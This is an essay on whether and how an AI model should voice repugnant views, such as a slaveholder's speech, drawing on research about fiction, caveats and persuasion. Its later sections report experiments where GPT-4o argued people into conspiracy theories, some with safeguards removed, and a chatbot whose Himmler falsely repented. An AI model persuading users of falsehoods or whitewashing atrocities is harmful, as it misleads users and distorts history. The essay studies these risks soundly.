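People are interested in immoral characters without being taught to be. In *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others*, Wylie and Gantman (2023) ran five experiments with 2,429 participants. They began with the most-watched Netflix programmes in the United States over five months. Among those for adults, 59% had a main character whom viewers rated as immoral. People spent more hours watching programmes with less moral main characters, though the correlation between morality and hours watched was small (−0.13). Viewers still thought they learned more from programmes with good main characters.

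Another of the experiments bears more directly on requests to a model. In it, 239 participants chose between two decks of cards for each of 30 invented people, who were labelled good, bad or ambiguous. If they chose the first deck, they learned what the person had done and were invited to imagine the person's feelings. If they chose the second, they saw only a face. The odds of choosing the first deck were about two and a half times as high for bad people as for good ones, which suggests that people want an explanation when they meet badness.

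Participants chose the cards even though they gave short third-person reports, such as that someone had fed flood victims and kicked their dog, rather than the bad person's own explanation. Curiosity did not guarantee learning. In two earlier experiments in the series, more curious people did no better on a memory test at the end, and they found what they learned about bad people less satisfying than what they learned about average ones. In one of these experiments, though, they remembered most accurately which people were bad.

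Wylie and Gantman also gave participants three questions from the Imaginative Resistance Scale. People who scored high were relatively less curious about morally ambiguous characters and, in one experiment, about bad ones too. A model that followed the high scorers' preferences would withhold explanations from low scorers who wanted them. Curiosity is evidence that someone will pay attention to the planter, but whether they understand him afterwards depends on what he says.

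### Which questions to present as open

Structured academic controversy assumes a question with two defensible sides. The philosopher of education Michael Hand offered a way to identify such questions in a 2008 article that develops an idea from Robert Dearden. Hand argues that teachers should present a question as open when people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. If the evidence and arguments settle the question, he thinks teachers should aim to show students the answer and the reasons for it, which he calls directive teaching. He rejects treating a question as open just because many people disagree about it, since many people can ignore good evidence. One of his examples was whether homosexuality is wrong. He argued that the arguments that it is wrong fail and that schools should teach this, though plenty of parents disagreed.

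The obvious objection is that someone has to decide which questions reason has settled. A Southern college in the 1850s would have taught the justice of slavery as settled. Hand can answer that the college would have misapplied the standard, which doesn't discredit the standard itself. That is correct, but it doesn't much help students whose teacher is mistaken. A company that trains a model makes this judgement for a great many people, so its mistakes would affect more people than a college's.

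Another worry is that Hand's criterion leaves almost every moral question open if there are no moral truths, or if reasonable people can disagree about nearly all of them. He needs some moral claims to be justified well enough to count as settled. The claim that slavery is wrong is about as strong a candidate as any, but it is much harder to say whether the ethics of eating meat is settled.

Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith object that the criterion is too rigid as a guide to teaching method. In a 2014 article they defend "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher openly holds a view but still encourages students to examine the arguments against it. Students may need that practice even on questions that have an answer, as Mill also argued. He made an exception for mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side", but not for morals or politics.

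None of this requires a model to refuse to write the planter's speech. Hand's criterion concerns what the teacher presents as the truth, and a teacher can be entirely directive about slavery while the class reads Fitzhugh. Similarly, the planter can take any view, but the model's default character should not treat the justice of slavery as an open question before or after the speech.

### An assignment in Oswego County

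In early 2017 a teacher in Oswego County, New York, asked high-school students to imagine they were Nazi officials and write a memo for or against the "Final Solution", the murder of Europe's Jews. The teacher assigned the sides. The instructions described the task as practice in finding evidence for positions that students might not share. Two students objected and asked the school to withdraw the assignment. The state education commissioner, MaryEllen Elia, at first defended it as an exercise in critical thinking. After public criticism and a closer look, she said it should not have happened and the teacher would not use it again.

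By Hand's criterion, the assignment was wrong to treat genocide as a question that a good enough memorandum could settle either way. Even a student who wrote a fluent memorandum would also have learned something false about how the Holocaust happened, because the officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 were coordinating a murder that had already begun and were not divided over whether to carry it out. Students would learn much more from the surviving minutes of the meeting, in which officials discuss the deaths of millions in the vocabulary of transport and labour.

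The planter's speech differs from this because Americans argued about slavery in public in the 1850s, planters made such speeches, and the student is asking how they defended slavery. The student also asked for the speech, whereas the students in Oswego County had to write their memoranda, and any Jewish student in the class could have been assigned to argue for the murders. A user who asked a model for the same memorandum would not be under that pressure, but the history in it would be just as bad. The model would do better to offer the minutes and explain them.

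### When arguing a side changes the arguer

The assignment also required students to invent their own reasons, and old evidence suggests that doing so can change people's opinions. In a 1954 experiment, Irving Janis and Bert King put male college students in groups of three. Each student gave a talk on one topic from a prepared outline, as if he sincerely held the position, and listened to the other two talks. The topics were how many cinemas would survive competition from television, how much meat the country would have, and how soon there would be a cure for the common cold. Speakers moved further towards the position than listeners did on cinemas and meat, but not on the cold.

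Janis and King suspected that speakers who improvised were persuading themselves with their own arguments. In a follow-up two years later, students who improvised a talk changed their opinions more than students who read one aloud. The effect might be weaker for moral convictions, since few students probably felt strongly about the future supply of meat, but it would be unwise to assume that it vanishes.

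This is awkward for the educational case, because Johnson and colleagues counted attitude change as one of the successes of controversy, while Janis and King found it in people who had argued whichever side the experimenter assigned them. The activity that makes a student think hard about a view may also make the view more attractive. Having students switch sides, as structured academic controversy does, is a sensible precaution, because a student who improvises arguments for both sides has persuaded himself of each.

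It also matters who does the arguing. A student who reads a planter's speech written by the model is like Janis and King's listeners, because he improvises nothing. He is less likely to persuade himself, and probably learns less about how the argument works. The user who plays the nephew is more like Janis and King's speakers, since he spends the evening thinking of reasons to agree. If the nephew instead came from Boston and thought slavery was wrong, the user would have to improvise replies to the planter, which would be safer for him and teach him more.

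### What needs the planter's own voice

A third-person summary can give the student much of what they want. In it, a historian can list the planters' arguments, explain where they came from, point out the false premises and explain why people with money invested in slaves found the arguments convincing. This can be more accurate than a speech in a planter's voice, because a planter would not mention the money. A summary also satisfies the kind of curiosity that Wylie and Gantman measured. None of the experiments on devil's advocates or classroom controversy compared a first-person speech with a third-person account of the same arguments, so the case for using the planter's voice depends on what a summary leaves out.

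A summary of the planter's arguments leaves out the outlook that connects them, which Camp calls a perspective. A student can infer that outlook from how the planter responds to a hymn or a bill for shoes, and from what he passes over in a speech as well as what he argues. A student can learn some of this with better authority from Fitzhugh's own writing, but only a planter voiced by a model can respond to a case the student has just invented. Those responses are useful only if they are faithful to the planter's outlook.

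Practice in replying needs an opponent too, but the opponent doesn't have to speak as "I". A model could tell the student, "A defender of slavery would answer that your factory hands starve when they fall ill", and the student would still have to find a response. The first person adds the pressure of facing someone who seems sure of himself and does not help. A student preparing for a debate may want that pressure, but one writing an essay on the economics of cotton doesn't need it.

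Neither the speech nor the summary can provide the benefit that Nemeth found. Her participants thought more widely because someone who sincerely disagreed had told them they were wrong, and a model that openly plays a part can't offer sincere disagreement. This matters little for slavery, since the student doesn't need to wonder whether the planter might be right. But a user who wants to test his view on a question that reason leaves open, such as whether to eat meat, would do better to find a person who disagrees with him.

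## How a voiced view comes to be taken as endorsed

A student who asks a model for a planter's speech defending slavery knows from the request that no planter is talking and that nobody is recommending slavery. That context can be lost. The student may remember the argument a month later but forget where it came from, or may forward the speech to a friend who never saw the request.

Laundering of endorsement occurs when a view voiced under a frame gains the standing of one that somebody credible holds or recommends. A view has standing when people treat it as something a sensible person might think, whether or not they hold it themselves. The term compares this to money laundering, which hides where money came from but leaves the money itself unchanged.

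Persuasion is different, because it changes what people believe rather than how respectable they think a belief is. The planter might convince a reader that some factory workers in 1850 ate worse than some slaves, while the reader still knows that no sensible person wants slavery back. The speech can also launder the view without persuading the reader, who might reject every sentence and still come away with the impression that thoughtful people disagree about slavery.

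People disgusted by a speech are unlikely to think better of its message, so the speech most likely to make an objectionable view seem acceptable is one polite enough to offend nobody.

Misinformation can spread without any laundering. One example is a speech that a slave owner called Willie Lynch supposedly gave in Virginia in 1712. In it, Lynch explains how to control slaves by setting them against each other. Historians regard the speech as a modern invention, but people have quoted it as genuine for decades, mostly to condemn slavery. Their mistake about its origin has not made slavery more acceptable to them.

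There are at least five ways in which a frame can fail to do its work:

- A belief leaves the fiction and joins what the reader believes about the world.
- The fiction makes the wrongdoer sympathetic.
- The audience forgets the caveat and remembers the message.
- The view gets a hearing, which suggests that it deserved one.
- Somebody copies the words and leaves the frame behind.

Psychologists have mostly measured people's beliefs and feelings, and have seldom measured whether people consider a view respectable. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how frames fail than of whether the view then comes to seem respectable.

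### Errors that readers take home from stories

Gendler's idea of export holds up well for plain facts. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories containing information about the real world. Readers later gave errors from the stories as answers to general knowledge questions, sometimes even when the errors contradicted well-known facts.

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that warning students about errors in stories did not make them rely on those errors less. To test whether reading left too little attention for spotting mistakes, they gave warned students stories written at the level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old, but this did not help either. Students relied less on the errors only when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, and even then the effect did not disappear. According to Dreyer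 (2013), who summarised the experiments for a blog on the psychology of fiction, readers later repeated 5% of the errors they had acknowledged.

Drawing attention to an error can even make readers more likely to repeat it. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found this in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* when they printed the phrases that readers needed to evaluate in red, so that readers no longer had to search for them. A model that marks the planter's doubtful claims without saying what is wrong with them might have the same effect.

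Readers don't come to believe everything in a story. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) proposes several mechanisms that mostly keep fact and fiction apart, such as remembering the source of a claim and asking whether its content makes sense. Readers also absorb a false fact more easily than an outlook, but the planter's figures for deaths in the cotton mills make his outlook seem reasonable, so a reader who comes away believing them has accepted part of his defence.

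Moral judgements can also shift quickly when people imagine circumstances that would make an act acceptable. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes experiments in which people judged acts such as an airline passenger's demand that a Muslim passenger be moved to another seat. On a scale from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 100, they generally rated such acts at about 5 to 10. They then completed the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…" and judged the act again, given the circumstances they had just imagined. The ratings rose to about 45 to 50. The effect was similar when people had only twenty seconds, enough to jot down a word or two. People who had only named the behaviour, for example as racism, did not change their ratings.

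Byrne takes this as evidence of the imagination's power over moral judgement. It is weaker evidence that anyone became more tolerant of bigotry, because participants had to assume the excuse was true when they answered the second question. Moving the man in the next seat is a different act if he had been rude, just as drowning a baby was a different act once the salt works existed. Participants rarely imagined a world with different moral norms, which fits the earlier evidence that readers accept new facts more easily than new principles.

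Still, some of the excuses are troubling. Several people imagined that the Muslim passenger had been acting suspiciously, which is what a bigot would say. The experiments did not test whether people later thought worse of real Muslim passengers, or whether the original act came to seem milder even without an excuse. The planter's audience does not have to invent excuses, because his speech supplies the kind master, the contented workers and the cruel alternative. A reader who half believes in them is imagining a version of slavery that is easier to forgive.

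### Sympathy for a murderer

Fiction might also soften people's judgment of the person who holds a view. Psychologists use the term "fictive pass" for the idea that people judge a wrongdoer more leniently when they believe he is invented. Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, using 25 minutes of a real police interview in which Russell Williams, a Canadian air force officer, gradually confesses to murder. They randomly told some viewers that the recording was real and others that it was an improvised web drama, with a cast list.

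Many viewers realized the cover story was false. The researchers excluded 37 of them and compared 42 viewers who believed the story with 44 who knew the interview was real. All ratings below run from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Told it was real | Believed it was fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Identified with Williams | 2.87 | 3.36 |
| Morally approved of him | 3.53 | 3.60 |
| Felt disgust at him | 5.42 | 5.55 |
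| Felt anger at him | 4.38 | 4.81 |
| Put the murders down to his personality | 6.00 | 5.81 |

Only the difference in identification was statistically significant (p = 0.039). Among viewers who thought they were watching fiction, those who felt more absorbed also identified with Williams much more, but this link was weak among viewers who knew he was real. Thompson and colleagues write at one point that the fiction label also made people more willing to approve of his actions, but the study's ratings don't show this.

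The result for identification is fragile, partly because it was one of many comparisons. Leaving out people who doubted the label also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, since sceptical viewers may differ from trusting ones. The excluded viewers gave an average of 3.11. Adding them back would reduce the difference from 0.49 to about 0.37, which would probably not be significant.

If the result is real, it is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from the planter. Viewers came closer to a murderer without approving of him or blaming him less, which is roughly what a history teacher hopes for. The experiment is weaker evidence about an evening of role-play, because its viewers watched a skilled detective corner the man and make the facts clear throughout. The user who plays the nephew has no detective to do this, and has to help put the planter at ease.

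### When the caveat fades before the message

During the Second World War, the American army showed soldiers a propaganda film and measured their opinions. Carl Hovland and colleagues found that the film had shifted opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this a sleeper effect, and suspected that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of its source and later forgotten the source.

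Later experiments complicated the explanation, because people could often still name the untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland then proposed that people remember both the source and the message, but thinking about the topic no longer brings the source to mind. In 1988, after 17 experiments, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues argued that the caveat and the message act like two opposed messages, and that the caveat loses its force faster when it comes last.

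*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data on messages that came with a reason to discount them, such as an unreliable source or a note declaring the conclusion false. On average, people who received these messages moved slightly towards them over time (*d* = 0.08, where *d* is the number of standard deviations by which opinions moved). But people who received no message moved by the same amount, so this wasn't a sleeper effect in the strict, "absolute" sense, which requires a discounted message to gain more influence than the passage of time explains. There was a "relative" sleeper effect, because messages from trusted sources lost influence (*d* = −0.21 or slightly more) while discounted messages held steady.

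An absolute effect did appear, with persuasion growing by *d* = 0.25, when the caveat came after the message and readers had both the ability and the motivation to think about it. The effect was larger when the caveat had worked well at first, because persuasion has less room to grow if the message has already persuaded people despite the caveat.

A model that writes a whole speech and then adds "these views are abhorrent", a common way of qualifying a perspective, puts the caveat where its effect fades fastest. The sleeper effect was also strongest in careful readers, such as a student studying the speech for an essay. A heading with the speaker's name and the date, placed before the speech, avoids part of the problem. But even immediately after reading, people who had received a message with a caveat were more persuaded than people who had read nothing (*d* = 0.19).

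The evidence comes mostly from university students and short messages on subjects such as a four-day working week. In 71% of the data sets, the caveat concerned the source's credibility. A reply from a man who escaped from the plantation goes beyond a caveat by giving readers its own reasons and story to remember. Its effect may last much longer than a disclaimer's, but the meta-analysis did not test that.

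Presenting a claim in fiction can also serve as a caveat. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007), people read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping in which the characters make 16 claims about the real world. Half of the claims were false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Readers' agreement with the truth fell by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale right after the story, and by 0.61 points in a separate group asked two weeks later. Readers also felt less sure of their answers right after the story, but that doubt had gone after two weeks.

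Appel and Richter call this an absolute sleeper effect, but their significant result is that the gap between true and false claims grew, partly because readers of the true claims shifted in the opposite direction. The extra shift on false claims was 0.27 points, with a standard error of 0.13 in each group, so it could be due to chance. They acknowledge that they did not test whether readers had forgotten the source was fiction.

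*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a plain argument or set of facts. Stories had more influence on attitudes, both immediately and later, but not on beliefs. If that holds for the planter, putting his case into a moving story would make readers little more likely to believe his statistics, but would do more to improve how they feel about him.

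### What a hearing suggests

Levy (2019), in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, argues that when a university invites a speaker who denies that the climate is warming, the invitation is itself evidence for his view. This is a reply to the usual defence of such invitations, that other people can rebut the speaker. Philosophers call this kind of evidence higher-order. It suggests that people who know about such things consider the speaker worth hearing, though it contains no information about temperatures. When the speaker's view is false, this evidence is misleading, and Levy thinks a university may reasonably decline to create it.

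Rebuttal does not remove the evidence of credibility that an invitation to speak provides. A scientist who refutes the speaker's graphs does not undo the invitation, and by agreeing to debate suggests that there is something to debate. A shorter version of the argument, Levy's (2019) *Why no-platforming is sometimes a justifiable position*, describes such evidence as very difficult to rebut and beyond the reach of argument. Levy also grants that free speech is valuable and that suppressing it has costs, so the argument is one consideration among several.

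Critics worry that a university could use this reasoning to exclude anyone it was confident was wrong, including people who turned out to be right. Some people will also take a refusal as evidence that the university could not answer the speaker, and the ban may give him a larger audience than the lecture would have. *Not up for debate* examines the common assumptions that link no-platforming to whether reason has settled an issue, and treats the reasons on either side as ones that stronger considerations can override. Hand's criterion may therefore not settle whether a university should host only debates on questions that reason leaves open.

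Whether the argument applies to a language model depends on how selective the model is. An invitation tells people something because universities invite few speakers. A model that writes whatever users request gives no such sign. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

> P(the model voices the view, if it is defensible) ÷ P(the model voices the view, if it is not)

Suppose a user comes across an unfamiliar political creed and puts the odds that it is defensible at 1 to 20, or about 5%. If a model writes 98% of the speeches people request for defensible views and 95% of those for indefensible ones, it is only 1.03 times as likely to write a requested speech when the view is defensible. Learning that the model has written a speech for the creed should therefore leave the user's estimate at about 5%. If the model instead writes only 10% of the speeches requested for indefensible views, the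 ratio is 9.8, and the user's estimate should rise to about one in three.

A model that refuses to voice most repugnant views lends more standing to the ones it does voice. A company that wants its model to refuse the worst speeches and write the rest should expect people to treat the model's choices as ratings of the speeches' merit. This assumes that users know roughly how often the model refuses and that they take refusals to be judgements of merit. Many users don't know how often it refuses or whether its refusals reflect merit. But anyone who has seen a model decline a harmless request may well assume that whatever it agrees to write has passed some test. An explicit statement that the model voices views it considers indefensible would weaken that inference, provided the statement were true and people believed it.

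People can also overestimate how many others hold a view simply because they have heard it often. In experiments that Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues published in 2007, hearing one person repeat an opinion three times raised estimates of its popularity nearly as much as hearing three people each state it once. These experiments come closer than most studies to measuring a view's standing. When a popular model argues for the same view in thousands of conversations, people who read its text in different places may mistake this single source for many.

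### Words that travel without their frame

In 1864 the French lawyer Maurice Joly published a satire in which Machiavelli and Montesquieu argue in hell. Joly gave Machiavelli a clever, cynical case for despotism, and meant readers to recognise Napoleon III in him. Some forty years later, forgers copied long passages from the satire into the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which they presented as the plan of a Jewish conspiracy to rule the world. The journalist Philip Graves proved the plagiarism in *The Times* in 1921 by comparing the two texts, but antisemites continued to print the *Protocols*.

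Joly gave his villain a name, an opponent who answered him and an obviously fictional setting. A careful writer could have done no more, but this did not stop someone else from using the villain's words for another purpose.

People may take a parody as sincere even after its author says he made it up. In 1967 Leonard Lewin wrote *Report from Iron Mountain*, a parody in the form of a secret government study, which concludes that lasting peace would be bad for society. He admitted in 1972 that he had made it up. Around 1990 a far-right publisher reissued it as a real government document, and Lewin sued for breach of copyright.

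These cases show that a speech can be separated from its fictional frame, but not how often this happens. Most villains' speeches are read only within their novels. The risk is probably higher for a model's text, because the reply comes with a copy button, the request that explains it is in a separate message, and a sceptical reader has no published edition to check. The "leaky" fiction that Voinea and colleagues describe can therefore reach strangers as well as the user. Period detail gives some protection. A planter's speech that mentions the Fugitive Slave Act and the price of cotton in 1854 is harder to pass off as a modern author's view than one that argues in general terms about natural hierarchy.

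### What experiments with models have shown

Models can change minds when they argue for one side. In the largest experiment so far, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same month that conversations with models had shifted voters' preferences before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

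Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked whether models are as good at promoting falsehoods as at correcting them in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then either argued against the theory or argued for it, which the researchers call "bunking". Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

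| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the model without safeguards. With safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative, and those who heard them trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the arguments against it. This difference in trust comes closest to laundering, since the model gained credibility by telling people that something they half suspected was true.

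The instruction to be accurate cut the share of plainly false claims in the bunking conversations from 23% to 6% and reduced the gain in belief by nearly two-thirds. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Companies have since replaced both models, so the refusal rates may no longer hold. The instruction also has a drawback for the history student, who can't study the planter's false claims if the planter makes only accurate ones.

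Nobody told these participants beforehand that the model had been assigned a side, so its arguments looked like its own opinion. The experiment shows what happens when people take a model's advocacy as sincere, as a reader would who found the planter's argument on its own. It didn't test what happens when people know that the side was assigned.

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested another kind of label, one that identifies the author. They gave about 1,600 Americans a policy argument written by a model, and told them that an AI had written it, that a human expert had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift. Readers can't learn from an authorship label whether the writer meant what the text says, which is what a reader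 of the planter's speech needs to know.

Corrections worked much better. After the bunking conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending lower than before the bunking conversations. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after bunking, then fell to 10 after the correction.

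This does not necessarily conflict with the failed warnings about fiction. Marsh and Fazio told readers that a story might contain errors, and Eslick and colleagues showed them where to look, but neither gave them the right answers. The second conversation gave the right answer for each claim. For the planter, that favours a note on which of his figures are false over a general statement that he was wrong. It is less clear whether the correction would last, because the researchers measured belief immediately after it, and caveats fade fastest when they follow the message.

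When participants composed mock social media posts, the debunking conversations considerably improved what they wrote, while the bunking conversations had little effect. People may be more careful about what they put their names to than about what they believe. But these participants wrote their own posts, and copying a speech that a model has already written takes much less conviction.

None of these experiments shows any of the five routes operating when a model voices a view under a visible frame. They do show that model-written arguments change beliefs, so readers would probably pick up false claims from a model's fiction as they do from a novelist's. The evidence on sympathy and on fading caveats comes from a film of a real interview and from messages that people wrote. Levy's argument about platforms applies to models only by analogy, and the best evidence on copying is historical.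 Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by showing people a model's planter speech with a heading, with a reply or with neither, and asking them a month later how many educated people today would defend such a view and whether the company that made the model finds it acceptable.

### The remorse of Heinrich Himmler

A model can also make a wrongdoer seem respectable by not voicing him as he really spoke. In January 2023, an app called Historical Figures Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, simulated conversations with thousands of dead people, including several leading Nazis. Users posted exchanges in which the app's Heinrich Himmler, who in life ran the SS and directed the murder of Europe's Jews, expressed regret for his actions. A 2024 UNESCO report on AI and the Holocaust noted that the app's Joseph Goebbels denied deliberately taking part in the genocide and claimed he had tried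 to prevent violence against Jews.

The real Himmler told SS generals at Posen in October 1943 that the extermination was a glorious page in their history, and that they had remained decent men while carrying it out. He killed himself in British custody in May 1945 without repenting. The app's version of Himmler condemns Nazism, which improves his image but not that of Nazism. A student who talks to him will come away believing that the organisers of the Holocaust knew it was wrong, when the most important thing to understand about the Posen speech is that Himmler was proud of the extermination.

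Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, repaired his reputation by expressing remorse. At the Nuremberg trials he accepted a general responsibility but denied that he had known about the extermination. He escaped the death penalty, and after twenty years in prison he published best-selling memoirs and became known as the good Nazi. In a 1971 letter that came to light in 2007, he admitted that he had been present when Himmler announced that all Jews would be killed. Speer worked on his reputation for decades, but a language model can give anybody a similar one in a single reply, probably because its training favours contrite and agreeable characters and because nobody has asked it to check the record.

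Himmler's record is easy to check because a recording of one of his Posen speeches survives. An invented planter has no record of his own, so if he says he has always known slavery to be a sin, the student needs to know whether men like him wrote such things in the 1850s and how many of them went on buying people afterwards.

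## When a model should adopt, refuse or qualify a perspective

Readers who balk at a passage often suspect that somebody is recommending something to them. A developer could treat their reluctance as a warning that a model, asked only to voice a view, has written something that works as a recommendation. As an argument, this runs:

1. People resist when words seem to ask them to agree with something about the actual world.
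2. A model's words can do this whatever the frame says.
3. So if people who understand the frame still resist, their resistance is evidence that the frame has failed.
4. Where the frame has failed, the model should qualify the perspective or refuse to voice it.

Here, a frame fails when the audience knows that the words are fiction, role-play or an assigned argument, but the words still work as a recommendation. The first step comes from Gendler's theory of export, and the rest applies that theory to a writer who can still change the text.

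### How much of the argument survives

Holbo would reject the argument at the start. He thinks people's fictional and actual moral horizons "go their separate ways all the time". Viewers cheer when a film's hero shoots the man who killed his dog, but they would want a neighbour who did the same arrested. If people can separate the two this easily, imaginative resistance must often have some other cause. Experiments have found several, including how weird a claim is and the genre of the story.

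The best support for the first step is Kathleen Stock's 2017 account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stock argues that some stories invite readers to conclude that a certain act would be right if the events were real. Readers who already believe the opposite refuse to *believe* that conclusion, and philosophers have mistaken this for a refusal to imagine it. Her account fits novels with a message better than it fits the single sentence about Giselda. A request for agreement is only one of several causes of resistance, so the first step holds only as a tendency.

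The second step is true, although Searle's theory of pretended assertion seems to rule it out. Under that theory, nobody is being asked to agree with the planter's speech if both parties know it is a performance. But a listener may not know this, or may lose sight of it. A stranger may read the speech without its heading, and a persona may start to comment on the user's real neighbours. Still, the second step means only that a frame *can* fail, and nobody has measured how often a visible frame fails when a model is speaking.

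The inference from resistance to a failed frame is more doubtful. Cain Todd's *Imaginability, Morality, and Fictional Truth* argues that what people can imagine depends on commitments they already have, and that people who believe in objective moral facts may resist more. If so, a developer who tests a speech on readers may learn only about the readers. Stear replies that resistance depends on what people think is wrong, whatever they think moral facts are. Readers who accept Giselda's act when the story says slavery awaits the girl still balk at the version without that detail, so resistance depends partly on the text, even if some readers resist more readily than others.

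How much one reader's resistance should count depends on how often readers resist for other reasons. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the frame around a speech has failed. Suppose also that 60% of readers would resist if it had failed, and that 30% would resist anyway out of disgust. Then

> odds of failure after one reader resists = (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.6 ÷ 0.3) = 0.5

which is a probability of one in three. Ten more readers with the same squeamishness would add little, because they would all resist for the same reason. The developer would learn more by giving half the readers the speech as it stands and the other half the same speech with a clearer frame. If resistance falls, the frame was too weak. If it stays the same, readers probably object to the content itself.

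The last step assumes that agreement would be bad. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to persuade readers that slavery was wrong, and she had no reason to tone it down because many of them resisted. The step should also require that the model have some reason, apart from anyone's resistance, not to recommend the view. It also leaves out the simplest remedy, since the model can often strengthen a weak frame and keep voicing the view.

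These changes lead to a more modest conclusion. If readers resist a view even when they know how it is framed, but resist it less when the frame is clearer, the model should make the frame clearer for any view it has independent reason not to recommend. It should refuse only when no frame is likely to be clear enough.

### Six questions about a request

A model answering a user cannot test its draft on two groups of readers, so it needs questions it can answer from the request.

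- *Is the view to be voiced or vindicated?* A character can hold the view, or the work can treat it as correct. Models have sometimes decided this without asking. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024), researchers gave models false statements to treat as true in a story. Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, a small model of that time, often wrote about a world where the statement was false and one person believed it.
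- *Does the listener only have to suppose the view, or to inhabit it?* A debate speech can stay close to supposing, while an evening with the planter cannot.
- *Is context supplied?* The text should show who is speaking, when, and what they stand to gain. Context that makes a verdict *correct* is a different matter, and it can spread lies if the story concerns a real group.
- *Will this listener see the frame?* The person who wrote the request usually will. A child, a lonely user in the fifth week or a stranger who finds the text online may not.
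- *Would the text work unchanged outside the frame?* The model can imagine the text without the request and the heading, and ask what a hostile reader could do with it.
- *Is there room for a reply afterwards?* A seminar has one built in.

How much one answer matters depends on the others, so they can't be added into a score. Whether a listener misses the frame matters far more when the text is a call to drive people out of their homes than when it is a harmless joke.

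The natural rival to these questions is a rule based only on expected harm. For each possible answer, a model would estimate

> expected harm = the sum, over possible bad outcomes, of (probability × severity)

and choose the answer with the lowest total. A fair version counts an essay left unwritten or a lesson not learned among the bad outcomes, since otherwise a model would do best by never answering anybody.

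### Seven requests

| Request | Voiced or vindicated? | Supposed or inhabited? | Context supplied? | Frame seen? | Works outside it? | Room for a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craig's shooting as black comedy | Vindicated, as a joke | Inhabited briefly | Yes | By most readers | Hardly | Readers provide it |
| Slaveholder's diary for a history class | Voiced | Inhabited | Date, place and owner | By the class | Partly | In the lesson |
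| Case for infanticide in a seminar | Vindicated, if the premises hold | Supposed | Premises stated | By the seminar | Yes | Yes |
| Persecutor persona for a thirteen-year-old | Voiced | Inhabited | Little | Not reliably | Partly | Only from the child |
| Dehumanising op-ed "for a novel" | Voiced by an invented columnist | Inhabited | None in the text | By the user only | Yes | No |
| Companion who shares a user's contempt | Voiced at first, later vindicated | Inhabited | The user's own life | Less each week | It is already about real people | Only if the companion disagrees |
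| Bentham's essay in 1785 | Vindicated | Argued | At length | He used none | Yes | Yes, had he published |

**Craig's shooting.** A user asks for "Death on a Freeway" as black comedy, keeping the last line, which praises Craig. The model should adopt the perspective, because readers of a comic version are supposed to balk at that line. *Poetic License*, a paper on learning morality from fiction, includes a comic version in rhyme that begins "Jack and Jill went up the hill to collect some stuff", and the nursery rhyme makes the praise hard to take seriously. Resistance here shows that the joke has worked, so a model that treated it as a fault would ruin the piece. A harm rule would also allow this, since the victims are invented and readers won't take Craig's behaviour as a guide to their own.

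The model should answer differently if the victims are real. In November 2023 a man shot dead two people at a protest that was blocking the Pan-American Highway in Panama. If the user wanted Jack and Jill to be those two people, the last line would praise an actual killing, and their families could read it. The model should keep the traffic jam but keep the victims fictional. A harm rule would also exclude this version, and it is a better explanation of why the families matter than any question about frames.

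Suppose a teacher asks for a week of diary entries from 1854 in which a slaveholding planter records the weather, a sick mule and the sale of a woman's son with the same calm. The model should adopt the planter's perspective and keep his calm tone. He isn't trying to persuade an opponent in his diary, so it shows his outlook better than a speech would, and pupils can answer it in the lesson that follows.

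The most likely failure is that someone mistakes the diary for a real document. The first line should therefore say that the diary is invented, and the planter should have an invented name. A harm rule also allows the diary, but it covers a problem that the six questions don't. Black pupils may fully understand that the diary is fiction and still have to listen to a classmate read racial abuse aloud. Unless the lesson is about that language, the model can leave most of it out, because the sale of the boy shows the planter's outlook well enough.

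**The seminar on infanticide.** Two philosophers published a case for infanticide in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in February 2012, and what followed shows how an academic frame can fail. In *After-birth abortion* (2012), Giubilini and Minerva argued as follows:

1. A person, in the sense that carries a right to life, can value her own existence enough that losing it is a loss to her.
2. Newborns, like fetuses, have no aims yet and so are not persons in this sense.
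3. A merely potential person is not harmed by failing to become an actual one, because nobody exists to suffer the harm.
4. The interests of actual people, such as the parents, therefore come first.
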